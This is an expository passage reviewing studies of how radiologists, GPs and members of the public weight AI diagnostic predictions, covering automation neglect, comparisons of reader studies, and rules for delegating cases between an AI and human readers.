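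About a third of the doctors largely ignored the AI. Suppose a third ignored it completely, nobody ignored the dipstick, and everyone else treated the two alike. The average revision would then be 33% smaller for the AI than for the dipstick, which is most of the 41% difference. So the average mainly reflects a split between doctors who used the AI and doctors who didn't, rather than mild suspicion among all of them.

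The doctors who ignored the AI worked in clinics that used less technology, but their prescribing and other measures of clinical practice were similar to those of the other doctors. They tended to be sceptical of the tool and to object that they couldn't see how it worked. Doctors who recognised that the AI drew on more data than they had were more likely to use it.

Distrust doesn't explain what the other doctors did. The dipstick test in the experiment is better at ruling out an infection than at confirming one. Huang and colleagues cite figures showing that it detects 81% of infections and correctly clears 58% of uninfected patients, so a positive result multiplies the odds of infection by about 1.9 and a negative one divides them by about 3. Doctors took this difference into account with the dipstick but not with the AI. They revised their estimates by about the right amount after a positive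 AI prediction but too little after a negative one, as if both were equally strong. As a result, they prescribed antibiotics more often after a negative AI prediction than after a negative dipstick.

Someone who distrusts AI in general should discount its positive predictions as well as its negative ones, so the pattern looks more like unfamiliarity. Doctors learn in training and practice how much weight to give a negative dipstick result, but they have had no such practice with an AI, even when they know its accuracy.

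The effect of distrust on the radiologists is harder to estimate. Only 16% of them thought the AI was inaccurate. If those readers had ignored it and all the others had given it full weight, the average weight would have been about 0.84, not 0.26. Most radiologists' estimated weights also fell between 0.1 and 0.4, rather than splitting into users and non-users as in the Danish result. Distrust could explain this only if nearly all the radiologists felt it mildly and most did not mention it in the survey. This is possible, because people may be polite about a tool when its suppliers are the researchers asking, and a radiologist can think an AI accurate and still trust their own eyes more.

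Agarwal and colleagues did not show any readers the AI's percentages as the opinion of another radiologist, so they could not check whether readers would underweight a colleague just as much. They note earlier research in which people under-respond to new information generally. If radiologists do the same, automation neglect may have little to do with the information coming from an AI.

### False beliefs about the AI and reluctance to revise

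Radiologists may also have combined the evidence sensibly but underestimated how strong the AI's evidence was. The accuracy chart in their instructions didn't show how to interpret an individual prediction, such as 40%. If this was the problem, better information about the AI's accuracy should lead people to give its predictions more weight.

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, tested this with 377 US adults who were not doctors. (DGP means data-generating process, here whatever produces the AI's advice.) Participants looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. They then saw an AI's prediction of whether the person was over or under 21, without a probability, and could revise their estimate. The AI was right 76% of the time. Participants' first estimates were on the correct side of 50% in 62% of cases,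 and their revised estimates in 66%, so they too captured only part of the possible gain.

About half of the participants received no information about the AI's accuracy. The rest learned its overall accuracy and, with every recommendation, its accuracy for people over and under 21. The two groups revised their estimates in much the same way.

Even the informed participants had not fully absorbed what they were told. The AI's "under 21" recommendations were right 80% of the time, but when Kovach and colleagues asked these participants afterwards, they guessed 62% on average. Half of the faces were under 21, so the true figure corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 4 and the guess to only 1.6. Someone who believed the guess would underweight the AI even if they reasoned correctly. But mistaken beliefs can't be the whole explanation, because informed participants' beliefs about the accuracy of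 "over 21" recommendations were close to the truth and about six percentage points higher than uninformed participants' beliefs, yet the two groups revised no differently.

Kovach and colleagues also fitted a version of the equation that Agarwal and colleagues used for the radiologists. The weights were 0.51 on the AI's advice and 0.78 on the participant's own estimate, which is again automation neglect. But the average conceals a pattern that the equation can't reproduce. Participants left their estimate unchanged 79% of the time, mostly when the AI agreed with them. When they did disagree with it, how much they moved depended on how sure they had been:

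- Participants who put the probability at 10% or less, and then heard "over 21", went from 2.5% to 31.8% on average. If the AI's evidence had been independent of theirs, the correct answer would have been about 7%.
- Participants who were just below 50%, and then heard "over 21", moved up by about 8 percentage points. The correct move would have been about 24.

Participants overreacted to the AI when they were initially sure and underreacted when they were initially undecided. Two other models predicted their revisions better than the equation did. In one, people keep their estimate if it already agrees with the advice. If it conflicts, they move it part of the way to 50%, the nearest estimate that would agree.

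The AI seemed to do most harm to radiologists who had been confident that disease was absent, which suggests another explanation for their lost accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues attribute such losses to radiologists ignoring the overlap between the AI's information and their own. But radiologists would also lose accuracy if they overreacted whenever the AI contradicted a confident opinion. The average weight they gave the AI could still be low if they underreacted in other cases.

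The result may not apply directly to the radiologists. They saw a percentage, which conveys much more than "more likely over 21". When that percentage was below 20%, they lowered their estimates on average, whereas a person following the rule above would leave an estimate of 30% alone because it is already on the same side of 50%. Most of the radiologists also had no recent answer to revise, because only readers in design 3 went back over cases they had just judged. Reluctance to change an answer therefore can't explain why the AI also failed to help in the other two designs.

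### Bonuses and liability

Perhaps the radiologists didn't try hard enough. Combining their own probability estimate with the AI's takes effort, and they faced no penalty for only glancing at the AI's prediction. If low effort is the cause, paying them for accuracy should make them use the AI more and become more accurate.

The bonus for accuracy seems to have had the first effect but not the second. Among readers who had only the X-ray, the AI's predictions moved estimates 3.3 percentage points closer to the AI's own without the bonus and 5.4 points closer with it. By itself, the difference of 2.1 points (standard error 0.8) looks like a real effect. But Agarwal and colleagues allowed the bonus to change the distance from the AI in four ways, of which this is one, and a joint test of all four was not significant (p = 0.17). When readers also had the clinical history, the difference was about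 half as large.

The bonus changed the AI's effect on readers' error by −0.002 (standard error 0.012). This is not a detectable improvement, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a reduction of about a tenth in average error. Readers with a bonus also didn't spend significantly longer on each patient.

If the bonus did move readers towards the AI, then more motivated readers gave the AI more weight and did no better, which is what we would expect if they were also counting shared evidence twice. It also seems less likely that the wording of the bonus encouraged readers to discount the AI, since readers eligible for it moved towards the AI, if they changed at all.

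But the bonus was small. The team set it so that about 30% of readers in the pilot would win the $120, an average of about $36 each. The recruiting companies received $450 to $780 for each radiologist's 60 readings. The experiment shows that a modest reward doesn't solve the problem, but it is weaker evidence of what radiologists would do if a mistake could harm a patient or end a career.

Concern about liability could also lead radiologists to raise their estimates when the AI's prediction is higher but not lower them when it is lower, because missing a disease that the AI flagged may be hard to defend in court. Radiologists did lower their estimates after low predictions, which rules out the simplest version of this explanation, that they report whichever probability is higher.

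A milder version of the liability explanation is still consistent with this result: readers might follow the AI in both directions but go further when it points towards disease. They would still lower their estimates after a very low prediction, but by too little, and they would tend to raise them after a middling one, as the radiologists did. But the experiment gave them little reason to favour disease. The cases came from past patients, nobody could sue, and readers gave their probability separately from their recommendation, so a cautious reader could recommend follow-up without exaggerating the probability. Any effect of liability would therefore have to come from habits formed at work.

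The Danish doctors were reluctant to accept a negative AI prediction but did not discount a negative dipstick. A general fear of missing an infection, which can become dangerous if untreated, would have led them to discount both. The liability explanation would fit if they specifically feared having to justify withholding treatment because of an AI prediction, since using a dipstick is standard practice and needs no defence. Unfamiliarity with the AI would lead to the same behaviour. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to vary who is held responsible for a missed infection while keeping the AI and its accuracy the same.

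## Comparing the finding with other reader studies

The estimate that radiologists give an AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight comes from one experiment with one AI. Researchers can't estimate this weight from most other reader studies, which don't collect probabilities from readers. But many report how well unaided readers, assisted readers and the AI alone did on the same cases, which allows a rough check. If the AI alone does better than the unaided readers, and the assisted readers still fall well short of it, the assisted readers haven't made full use of its predictions.

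### How much of the gap assistance closes

Most reader studies report two percentages. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom a reader identifies as ill, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom a reader correctly clears. Anyone can raise one at the expense of the other, for instance by calling every patient ill, so we need to look at both. A simple way is to add them and subtract 1, which gives 0 for guesswork and 1 for perfect answers. The comparison is then:

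gap closed = (assisted − unaided) ÷ (AI alone − unaided)

A result of 0% means readers did no better with the AI, and 100% means they did as well as the AI alone.

In *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied intussusception, in which one part of a small child's bowel slides into the next and can block it. Ultrasound detects this very reliably, but many hospitals can't offer it at all hours, so the team built an AI that uses ordinary abdominal X-rays to pick out the children who need an ultrasound. Three radiologists read the X-rays of 158 children, 49 of whom had the condition, and read them again six months later with the AI's output.

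| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sum minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided readers | 49.7% | 77.1% | 0.268 |
| Assisted readers | 47.6% | 93.0% | 0.406 |
| AI alone | 81.7% | 81.7% | 0.634 |

Assistance raised the score by 0.138, about 38% of the possible 0.366 increase. All of the improvement came from fewer false alarms.

Much of the improvement also came from one reader. A first-year trainee closed 60% of the gap, a second-year trainee 10%, and a specialist with more than ten years' experience 32%. Together, the second-year trainee and the specialist closed 20%. The first-year trainee raised 49 false alarms among the 109 healthy children at the first reading and only 8 at the second, but by then had six more months of training. Without the AI, the second-year trainee's specificity was already 87%, compared with the first-year trainee's 55%, so ordinary learning could explain a good part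 of the change.

The sensitivity figures are the clearest sign of underweighting. The AI alone detected 40 of the 49 ill children, while the three assisted readers detected 25, 20 and 25. The readers must therefore have rejected at least 15, 20 and 15 of the AI's correct detections, or at least 50 out of 120 in total.

However, the readers may not have realised that they were rejecting the AI's predictions. Lee and colleagues counted any score above about 30% as a positive prediction, but the readers saw two scores, one for intussusception and one for its absence. If the two add up to 100%, as they usually do in such programs, a child with a 40% score for intussusception also had a 60% score against it. A reader who took that as a negative prediction would have thought they were following the AI. How much this matters depends on how many of the ill children had scores between 30% and 50%.

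### How the answer depends on the measure

The 38% figure weights a percentage point of sensitivity and a percentage point of specificity equally. Unaided readers missed 24.7 ill children on average and raised 25.0 false alarms. Assisted readers missed 25.7 and raised 7.7, and the AI alone missed 9 and raised 20. Instead counting patients, with every error weighted equally, assistance closed 79% of the gap between unaided readers and the AI. If missing a blocked bowel is five times as bad as ordering an unnecessary ultrasound, it closed 15%.

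The published AUCs suggest that using the AI closed 68% of the gap between the readers and the AI, because the readers' overall AUC rose from 0.640 to 0.792, against 0.862 for the AI alone. But no reader's AUC was above 0.723 with the AI, and the average gain per reader was 0.069, less than half of the overall gain. The overall figure probably reflects the three readers' combined answers, and a child in an emergency department at night is unlikely to have three radiologists reading the images. Anyone assessing a reader study should therefore calculate the gap for each reader, using the errors that matter for the decision.

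### What the gap cannot show

A reader who closes the whole gap with the AI may still not be using it correctly. The radiologists in the main experiment had useful information that the AI lacked, so a reader who only matched the AI would have wasted some of it. The proper target is the Bayesian benchmark, which researchers can't calculate from yes-or-no answers.

A shortfall also doesn't show what mistake readers made. They may have given the AI too little weight, counted shared evidence twice, or estimated the probability of disease correctly but wanted to be surer before calling a patient ill.

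The calculation does not work if the AI is less accurate than the readers. Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, asked seven radiologists to look for fractures in children with brittle bone disease. The AI alone was correct on 74.8% of the examinations, unaided readers on 83.4% and assisted readers on 90.7%. The formula gives −85%, which is meaningless because the readers improved with assistance and were then far more accurate than the AI alone.

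An AI weaker than the reader can still help if it makes different mistakes. Among the 42 examinations without a fracture, the AI alone raised 18 false alarms and the unaided readers about 10. With the AI's output, the readers raised about 5, probably because it showed nothing in some of the places where they had suspected a fracture. They also repeated some of its mistakes. The AI missed 80 of the 206 individual fractures, and the readers' sensitivity for these fell from 79.9% to 77.1% when they used its output.

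### Studies in which assistance helped

*Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested eighteen readers on 125 chest X-rays, 52 of which showed air trapped around the lung. The readers fell into six groups, ranging from qualified radiologists to radiographers (the staff who take the X-rays) in their first year of work. Every group did better with the AI's help but still worse than the AI alone. The groups closed between 31% (senior radiographers) and 64% (junior radiographers) of the gap between their unaided performance and the AI's, and qualified radiologists closed 44%.

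In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (Nakamura, Wada and colleagues, 2026), six intensive-care doctors looked for pneumothorax in patients lying on their backs, which makes it harder to see. With the AI's help, the three residents closed 85% of the gap between their unaided performance and the AI's, mainly because they missed fewer cases. The three experts were already slightly more accurate than the AI, and they improved further with its help by raising fewer false alarms. These comparisons with the AI alone are only approximate, because the team tested the AI on all the cases, while each doctor read a selection with a higher share of pneumothorax patients.

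*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025) is more informative. Seventeen radiologists in Singapore each read the mammograms of 500 women, half of whom had cancer, first without and then with an AI. The AI alone had an AUC of 0.93. We can work out its sensitivity and specificity from the published counts of disagreements. In 1,000 assisted readings of cancers by consultants, the AI was right and the consultant wrong 157 times, and the reverse happened 66 times. The AI's sensitivity was therefore 79.6%, which is 9.1 percentage points higher than the consultants' 70.5%. The counts for senior and junior residents give the same sensitivity, and the counts for all three groups give a specificity of 90.8%.

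The table shows the share of the gap closed in these studies. The score is the AUC for the first two rows and sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 for the others.

| Task and readers | Unaided | Assisted | AI alone | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, qualified radiologists | 0.908 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 44% |
| Pneumothorax, junior radiographers | 0.607 | 0.837 | 0.965 | 64% |
| Pneumothorax lying down, residents | 0.435 | 0.535 | 0.553 | 85% |
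| Pneumothorax lying down, experts | 0.565 | 0.636 | 0.553 | Already ahead |
| Mammography, junior residents | 0.515 | 0.579 | 0.704 | 34% |
| Mammography, senior residents | 0.521 | 0.608 | 0.704 | 48% |
| Mammography, consultants | 0.645 | 0.675 | 0.704 | 51% |

Consultants gained fewer percentage points from the AI than residents did, as Goh and colleagues emphasise, but they also had less to gain. They closed at least as large a share of the gap, although the consultants' figure of 51% is very uncertain because their improvement is small enough to be due to chance. The result therefore doesn't show that experienced radiologists are more resistant to an AI's predictions.

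When an AI clearly outperforms the readers, its assistance typically closes between a third and two thirds of the gap. In *Ultrasound-based deep learning radiomics for enhanced axillary lymph node metastasis assessment*, a study of cancer spread to the lymph nodes, two radiologists closed 46% and 50% of the gap to a very accurate AI. Assisted readers therefore commonly fall short of a better AI, but it is less common for them to show no average improvement, as in the main experiment.

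One objection to the main experiment is that its diagnostic standard comes from a panel of radiologists, who may make the same errors as the readers. These studies also address that objection, because they used other standards. Lee and colleagues used ultrasound, and Goh and colleagues used biopsies and two years of follow-up. Assisted readers did worse than the AI alone by those standards too.

The main experiment's results differ from the others partly because researchers measure improvement differently. Most other studies report AUC or yes-or-no answers instead of probability error, and on those measures the main experiment's results are closer to theirs. Its better readers gained at least 0.02 in AUC, similar to the 0.025 gained by qualified radiologists in the pneumothorax study by Ho and colleagues. Martin found a slight rise in yes-or-no accuracy.

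### Chest X-ray studies, old and new

Other reader studies have also found that AI help closes only part of the gap between readers and the AI. AuntMinnie's *AI outperforms physicians for interpreting chest x-rays* describes a 2019 study in which the AI alone had an AUC of 0.979. With its help, the AUCs of different groups of physicians rose from 0.814–0.932 to 0.904–0.958, closing a little over half of the gap at either end of the range. *Diagnostic effect of artificial intelligence solution for referable thoracic abnormalities* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2022) used a random sample of consecutive clinic patients, and more than half of the abnormalities were of kinds the software was not designed to detect. The AI's AUC was only 0.901, and readers improved from 0.861 to 0.886, closing 62% of the gap. The figures in *Validation of a Deep Learning Model for Detecting Chest Pathologies* (Ajmera,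 Onkar and colleagues, 2023) imply that readers closed 53% of the gap.

A more recent study seems to show readers with AI help doing much better than the AI alone. Giuliani, Masci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities*, had two radiologists with less than a year's experience read 500 X-rays. The AI had a sensitivity of 96.9% but a specificity of only 63.9%. With its help, the radiologists' sensitivity rose from 80.6% and 82.9% to 99.7% and 99.0%, while their specificity fell by about six points to 87.8% and 89.5%.

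We should give these figures little weight because the senior radiologist who set the standard also used the AI. If that radiologist accepted a false alarm from the AI, a junior reader who accepted it too would get credit for a correct finding. The published numbers also conflict, since one assisted reader's percentages imply lung nodules reported in about 95 patients, but the article lists only 66 nodules for that reader. Giuliani and colleagues noticed that the junior readers had accepted some false alarms without much scrutiny, which suggests automation bias rather than neglect.

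A team at the Technical University of Munich used a better design in 2026, according to EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy*. Five radiologists read X-rays from 1,200 consecutive patients once unaided and once with each of four commercial AIs, with at least two weeks between sessions and the cases in random order. None of the AIs consistently improved accuracy. For fluid around the lungs and for nodules, some combinations of radiologist and AI were less accurate than the radiologist alone because they produced more false alarms.

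This is close to the result of the main experiment, but EMJ gives no figures for the AIs alone. Without those figures, we can't tell whether the radiologists failed to benefit from good predictions or trusted bad ones. The extra false alarms suggest that, in some combinations, they followed the AI when they should not have.

### Stronger and weaker AIs

The biggest reason for the conflicting results may be that "AI" covers products of very different quality. *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals 'Significant Variability' with AI CXR Software* (Hall, 2026) reports a comparison of seven manufacturers' programs for detecting lung cancer on chest X-rays. The least sensitive program detected 20.8% of the cancers and the most sensitive 77.8%. A radiologist would be right to give the least sensitive program little weight when it indicates no cancer.

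According to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that working with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI, and made them worse when the AI was better. The studies here fit this pattern if "worse" means worse than the AI alone. The experts in intensive care and the radiologists who examined children with brittle bones were at least as good as their AIs, and they did better with the AI than either did alone. Readers who were much worse than their AI improved with its help, but still did worse than the AI alone.

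Underweighting would produce this pattern. A reader who relies mostly on their own judgment loses little if the AI is no better than they are, but a lot if it is much better. A reader who combined both sources correctly would do at least as well as the better one alone.

Some readers seem to take what is useful from an AI and reject the rest. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging*, a 2026 study of brain scans, the AI detected 94.1% of strokes but correctly cleared only half of the patients without one. With its help, the readers' sensitivity rose from 74.6% to 90.6%, while their specificity fell only from 88.8% to 84.0%. They gained most of the AI's advantage in sensitivity and avoided most of its false alarms. In *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), senior radiologists graded mammograms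 slightly worse than the AI on their own, but better than it with its help.

### Enriched cases and what readers expect

Enrichment lets researchers use fewer patients, but it can make sensible readers appear to neglect the AI. Half of the women in the Singapore study had cancer, but Goh and colleagues did not tell the readers that the set was enriched.

A positive prediction from that AI has a likelihood ratio of about 8.7. If half of the women have cancer, a woman with a positive prediction has a 90% chance of having it. Cancer is far rarer in ordinary screening. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, includes a trial in which screening with AI detected about six cancers per 1,000 women. At that base rate, a woman with a positive prediction has only about a 5% chance of having cancer.

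The Singapore radiologists saw the AI's output and rejected 26% of its correct detections and 87% of its false alarms. In the study, 72% of the positive predictions they rejected were cancers. If they rejected predictions at the same rates while screening 1,000 women, six of whom had cancer, they would reject about 80 false alarms and only one correct detection. The readers must have noticed that cancer was common in the study, but they may have kept some of the caution about positive predictions that is useful in routine screening. Some of their apparent underweighting of the AI could therefore come from underestimating how common cancer was in the study.

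The main experiment did not use enrichment, so enrichment can't explain its result. It could have affected the results of the pneumothorax study by Ho and colleagues, in which 42% of the X-rays showed the condition and the team deliberately included many with skin folds that resemble it.

### What readers saw and whether they looked

The studies also gave readers different information. CheXpert's users saw a probability for each condition. Nakamura and colleagues' doctors saw a coloured map over the suspicious area, without a label for the type of abnormality, although the software detects three types. Such a map shows the reader where to look, but the reader has to judge what the AI has found and how strong the evidence is. It may help most with abnormalities that the reader has overlooked, since the reader can then check the marked area. In line with this, *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection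 in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, a 2026 review, finds that AI usually raises readers' sensitivity for fractures and leaves their specificity almost unchanged.

In routine work, radiologists may not look at the AI's output at all. In *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues (2026) compared a period when a hospital's radiologists could not use an AI for detecting fractures with a later period when its use was optional. In the later period, the AI alone detected 93.5% of fractures and the radiologists detected 90.0%.

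We can't calculate how much of the gap the AI closed, because the two periods had different patients and the AI did better in the second. A better comparison is how often the radiologists missed a fracture that the AI detected. Without access to the AI, they missed 63 of about 545, or 11.6%. With access, they missed 57 of about 530, or 10.8%. Access to the AI therefore made almost no difference to how often they missed these fractures. The radiologists may have seen the AI's output and rejected it, or they may never have opened it. Only rejecting it would be underweighting in the sense the main experiment measured.

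### Experience, reading order and commercial ties

Less experienced readers usually gain more from AI, at least in percentage points. In Ho and colleagues' study, junior radiographers gained 0.230 in AUC and qualified radiologists gained 0.025. A study with many trainees will therefore report a larger average benefit than one with specialists, even if both groups respond to the AI in the same way. Experience with the AI itself may also matter. None of the Singapore radiologists had read mammograms with AI before. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed hospital radiologists who rejected fewer of the AI's positive findings in their second year of using it.

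In many studies the assisted reading always came second, so practice or a second look could account for part of the improvement. Among these, the studies by Lee, Ho, Goh, Pauling, Ajmera and Giuliani and their colleagues left one to six months between readings, while Nakamura and colleagues had doctors look at each X-ray again immediately. *Added Value of Deep Learning-based Detection System for Multiple Major Findings* (2021) warned that reading order and memory may have biased earlier chest X-ray studies. Jin and colleagues avoided the problem by having each physician read about half of the X-rays with the AI first and the other half without it first. Their readers still improved with the AI, so reading order doesn't explain all of the gains, but it probably makes some of them look too large.

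If so, readers in the other studies closed even less of the gap than the figures suggest. Reading order therefore makes it more likely that assisted readers fall short of stronger AIs, but it also weakens the evidence that assistance helps.

Commercial ties could also influence the results, because a company that wants to sell an AI benefits from showing that it helps. Some researchers in the study by Ajmera and colleagues worked for DeepTek, which made the software they tested. AuntMinnie's *AI improves x-ray reads for rads with varying experience* reports that consultants for the manufacturer Gleamer took part in a 2023 study that found higher sensitivity for every group of readers. Companies and researchers who build an AI can choose cases that suit it or leave disappointing results unpublished.

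But commercial ties don't clearly account for the differences here. Readers in the study by Ajmera and colleagues closed 53% of the gap, which is within the range found by Ho and colleagues, who declared no conflicts of interest. Lee and colleagues tested an AI they had developed themselves, and their readers detected slightly fewer of the ill children with it than without it.

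## Deciding which cases go to the AI, the radiologist or both

If radiologists make poor use of an AI's predictions, a hospital can delegate cases, which means assigning each one to the AI alone, a radiologist who doesn't see the prediction, or a radiologist who does. Agarwal and colleagues worked out the best delegation rule for their chest X-rays. The rule depends only on the AI's prediction, which can be computed before any radiologist opens the image.

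### What each option costs

For each AI prediction, the rule picks the option for which this sum is lowest:

value of a missed diagnosis × expected diagnostic loss + cost of the reader's time

The diagnostic loss counts wrong follow-up decisions, with a missed diagnosis as 1 and a needless follow-up as about half. The team estimated this ratio from the probabilities and follow-up recommendations that readers gave in the experiment. The median estimate was 0.49, which means recommending follow-up when the probability of disease is above about one third. Estimates varied widely between readers, and more than a quarter were above 1, meaning that a needless follow-up was considered worse than a missed diagnosis.

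A radiologist's reading costs $10, roughly what the team paid per patient. The cost is the same with or without the AI's prediction because reading times were similar, and the prediction is free. Nobody knows the dollar value of a missed diagnosis, so the team solved the problem for values from $1 to $100,000.

To estimate each option's expected loss, the team averaged its loss for each patient, then smoothed these averages over patients with similar AI predictions. The estimate uses the decisions readers actually made, so it doesn't depend on why assisted readers fell short.

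### Two invented predictions

Suppose a missed diagnosis costs $1,000 and a needless follow-up costs $500. The AI predicts a 5% chance of illness for each patient in one group of 100 and a 40% chance for each patient in another group of 100. The predictions are calibrated, so 5 patients in the first group and 40 in the second are ill. The AI alone recommends follow-up when the predicted chance is above one third, so it recommends follow-up for nobody in the first group and everybody in the second.

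| AI's prediction | Who decides | Missed diagnoses | Needless follow-ups | Loss | Total cost per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | AI alone | 5 | 0 | 5 | $50 |
| 5% | Unaided reader | 2 | 10 | 7 | $80 |
| 5% | Assisted reader | 3 | 5 | 5.5 | $65 |
| 40% | AI alone | 0 | 60 | 30 | $300 |
| 40% | Unaided reader | 12 | 20 | 22 | $230 |
| 40% | Assisted reader | 11 | 28 | 25 | $260 |

At 5%, seeing the prediction helps the radiologist, but the AI alone still does better. Placing a higher value on avoiding a missed diagnosis wouldn't change that, because the AI alone has the smallest loss even before we count the radiologist's time.

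Among patients the AI scores at 40%, it can't separate the ill from the healthy. An unaided reader partly can, and this is worth more than $10. But if a missed diagnosis cost only $100, the same errors would cost $30 per patient with the AI alone, $32 with an unaided reader and $35 with an assisted one, so the AI would decide these cases too.

A radiologist who correctly combined the AI prediction with their own reading might miss only 8 patients in the second group and order 16 needless follow-ups. At $1,000 per missed diagnosis, the cost would then be $170 per patient, and the hospital should show the radiologist the prediction.

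### Results for airspace opacity

If a missed airspace opacity is assigned a cost of less than $100, the AI alone should decide almost all cases. At $100, a radiologist's $10 reading pays for itself only if it prevents the equivalent of one missed diagnosis in every ten patients. Few hospitals would set the cost of a missed diagnosis that low, so the results for higher costs matter more.

If the value is high enough, radiologists take part in 51% of cases, and in most of these they read without the AI's prediction. The other 49% still go to the AI alone, even though the $10 then matters little, because radiologists would not reduce the loss.

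The best rule is very different for readers who match the Bayesian benchmark. On average, the prediction can't make their decisions worse, so there is no reason to withhold it. Above $100, the share of cases that should go to assisted readers rises steeply. But even at $10,000, 21% of cases should stay with the AI, because paying the $10 for a reader wouldn't change the decision.

Unaided readers take 2.8 minutes per patient, and their loss is equivalent to about 12.4 missed diagnoses per 100 patients. That loss is large, since the panel found an airspace opacity in about 16% of patients, and recommending follow-up for nobody would therefore miss about 16 diagnoses per 100. The mix of options with the smallest loss improves on the unaided readers and saves $4.90 of reader time per patient, as we would expect if 49% of patients need no $10 reading. If the remaining cases take as long as the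 average one, reading time falls to about 1.4 minutes per patient.

The results are similar if the team prices reading at $3.60 a minute instead of a flat $10, and the pattern is the same for cardiomediastinal abnormality. But the results come from 324 patients, only about 50 of whom had an airspace opacity. Choosing whichever option looks best at each prediction also tends to exaggerate the gain, since some options look best by luck. The rule would have to be tested on new patients and readers to find out how well it works.

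### Predicting how people respond to delegation

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, ran that kind of test outside radiology. They used one experiment to design delegation rules and a second to try them out. Members of the US public, who could search the web, judged whether statements from Wikipedia were true or false. The AI was GPT-4o, a leading language model in mid-2024, and had no web access.

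The method needs only one curve from the people involved, V(x), which gives the share of cases they classify correctly when they see a calibrated AI probability of x. It assumes that accuracy depends on the AI's message only through the probability the message implies, so people who see "70%" must do as well as people who see a message that means "either 50% or 90%, equally likely".

To estimate the curve, the team showed 1,501 people the AI's predictions for 30 statements each. When the prediction was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, while the AI alone would have been right 50% of the time. When its predictions were confident, the AI alone did better, because people didn't follow it closely enough. The curves crossed at 33% and 69%, so the best rule assigns statements with predictions outside that range to the AI and the rest to people.

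The shape of the curve determines whether people should see the exact prediction. Suppose the prediction is 40% for half of the statements and 60% for the other half. People who see the exact figures achieve the average of V(40%) and V(60%), while people who learn only that the average is 50% achieve V(50%). If the curve is bowl-shaped, showing the exact figures is at least as good as showing the average. The estimated curve was bowl-shaped but nearly flat in the middle, so the exact figures should add little in the cases people decide.

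The team then used the curve to predict the accuracy of five rules and tested the rules on 2,000 new people, each of whom judged eight statements under each rule.

| Rule | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people see its prediction for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without it | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see every prediction | 73.5% | 72.3% |
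| People decide everything and see one of three averaged predictions | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. Giving people the uncertain cases therefore helped, but showing them the predictions for those cases added only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, which could be due to chance. This agrees with the radiology result that people and the AI should mostly work on separate cases. But when people had to decide every case, seeing the predictions raised their accuracy by about 3.5 points, whereas the radiologists gained nothing on average.

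The method can be used without knowing why people underuse the AI, which is helpful because the reasons seem to differ between groups. The fact-checkers mainly trusted their own information too much. Correcting this would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would have added only 0.1. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to advice.

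Delegation can also change how people judge the cases they receive. The radiology analysis assumes that radiologists' accuracy on a given X-ray doesn't depend on which other cases they are sent. In the fact-checking experiment, suppose the AI accepts every statement with a prediction above 58% and people judge the rest without seeing the predictions. If people behaved as before, they would be right 61.2% of the time. The curve predicts 65.3%, because people who know the rule know that fewer of their statements are true. Nobody tested this rule, but the second experiment supports the reasoning. On statements with low predictions, people were right 61% of the time without the AI and 73% of the time when told only that 24% of such statements were true.

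A radiologist who knows the delegation rule is in a similar position, since they can infer from receiving a case that the AI was unsure about it. Suppose 15 of 100 patients are ill and the AI keeps 49 patients, of whom only one is ill. Among the other 51, the base rate is 27%. If the X-ray evidence has a likelihood ratio of 2, a radiologist who starts from the usual 15% arrives at 26% and recommends no follow-up, while one who starts from 27% arrives at 43% and recommends it.

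The method would be harder to justify in radiology, because its assumption often fails when people and the AI share evidence. In the extreme case, a reader and an AI have the same information. If the AI's prediction is 50%, the reader can only guess. But if the AI is certain in every case and the reader is told only that half of the patients are ill, the reader is also certain and always right. Both messages imply a 50% chance of illness, yet the reader's accuracy is 50% in the first case and 100% in the second. Amin and colleagues make the same objection. Among the fact-checkers the overlap was small, with correlations between their estimates and the AI's of 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. Even so, fact-checkers without the AI did 1.6 points better than predicted, probably because the statements the AI was sure about were also easier for people.

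### What radiologists can add when algorithms agree

A rule based on the AI's prediction treats all patients with the same prediction alike. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) ask whether experts can tell such patients apart. They divide patients into groups within which no algorithm in a chosen set helps predict who is ill. If a radiologist's opinion still predicts disease within a group, the radiologist knows or notices something that these algorithms don't capture. Alur and colleagues prove that, if the algorithms really are uninformative within that group, a simple formula based on the radiologist's opinion has a smaller squared error there than any of the algorithms.

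They applied the method to eight algorithms from a public competition and 500 chest X-rays, with the majority vote of five radiologists as the standard. On atelectasis, three other radiologists did about as well overall as the algorithms. But all eight algorithms gave a positive answer for 148 patients (29.6%), so they couldn't distinguish between these patients. The three radiologists correctly ruled out atelectasis in 42.9%, 47.6% and 19.0% of the patients in this group who didn't have it.

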